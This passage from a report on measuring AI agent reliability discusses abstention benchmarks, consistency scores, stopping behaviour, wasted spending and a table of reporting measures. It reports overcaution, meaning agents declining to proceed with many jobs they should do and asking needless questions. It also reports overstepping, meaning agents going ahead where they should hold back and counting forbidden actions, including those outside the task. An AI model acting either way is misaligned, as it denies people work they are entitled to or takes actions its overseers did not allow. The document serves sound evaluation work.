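Liu and colleagues also used models to write the tasks and build the environments, so they can produce new tasks if developers train on the old ones. Three people each reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94% to 98% as well designed. Older benchmarks can be much worse. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline test lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks.

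Even a test with well-designed tasks may have a different mix of tasks from real work. In AgentAbstain, the agent should hold back in exactly half the tasks, but a firm's agent might need to hold back in only 10 of every 1,000 jobs. At the rates above, Claude Opus 4.7 would then fail to go ahead with about 233 of the other 990 jobs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with about 94. Opus would wrongly go ahead with about two of the 10 jobs where it should hold back, and Gemini with three or four. If every failure to go ahead is an unnecessary question, Opus is the better choice only when a wrong action costs more than about 100 times as much as a question. The two models have practically the same paired accuracy, so the firm needs both rates and its own costs to choose between them.

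### What to report about a control policy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures covering consistency, resistance to disturbances, predictability and safety. For consistency, they run each task several times, calculate the success rate *p*, and average this score over all tasks:

$$C=(2p-1)^2.$$

A controller that succeeds at a task half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times out of ten scores 0.64. One that always fails scores 1 because its results never vary, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

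A good report should also show whether the controller stops for the right reason. The mostly small models in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) recognised that search results were useless but kept searching. An agent that always stops at its limit can still have a high success rate, so the paper recommends comparing runs at the same step. If the controller stops because of the evidence, it should stop at step six more often after five useless results than after one.

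Tests of control policies should report spending on failed work separately. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, 57% of what Muse Spark 1.3 spent on database queries went to tasks on which it scored below 5 out of 100. It averaged 250 model calls per task, about three times as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored highest overall.

For the migration controller, a sound report would include these measures:

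| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Acting and abstaining | The success rate on each version of matched tasks, and on both together |
| Quality of stops | How often the controller withheld the action, named what was missing and said what it needed |
| Harm | The number and severity of forbidden actions, including those outside the task |
| Timing | How soon it stopped once it had enough evidence, and how often a limit stopped it instead |
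| Cost | The total cost divided by the number of successful jobs, and the share spent on failed ones |
| Consistency | How much success and cost varied when the same job was repeated |
| Confidence | Calibration, and whether successes received higher confidence than failures |
| Delegation | The gain in accuracy and time over the same model working alone on an equal budget |
| Conditions | The model, harness, limits, judge and number of tasks |

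These figures can also help separate two controllers with similar success rates. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) found that comparing agents only by success produced a tie on about 75% of tasks, while comparing how their progress developed over time reduced this to about 35%. Labels such as MAST's failure types can then help explain why one controller did worse.

The report should also give the uncertainty in each comparison. With 80 tasks, Arjmandi's 95% interval for the difference between Opus 4.8's two harnesses ran from −10.0 to +7.5 points. Halving that range would take about 320 similar tasks, so a company with a few dozen practice migrations can detect only large differences between controllers.
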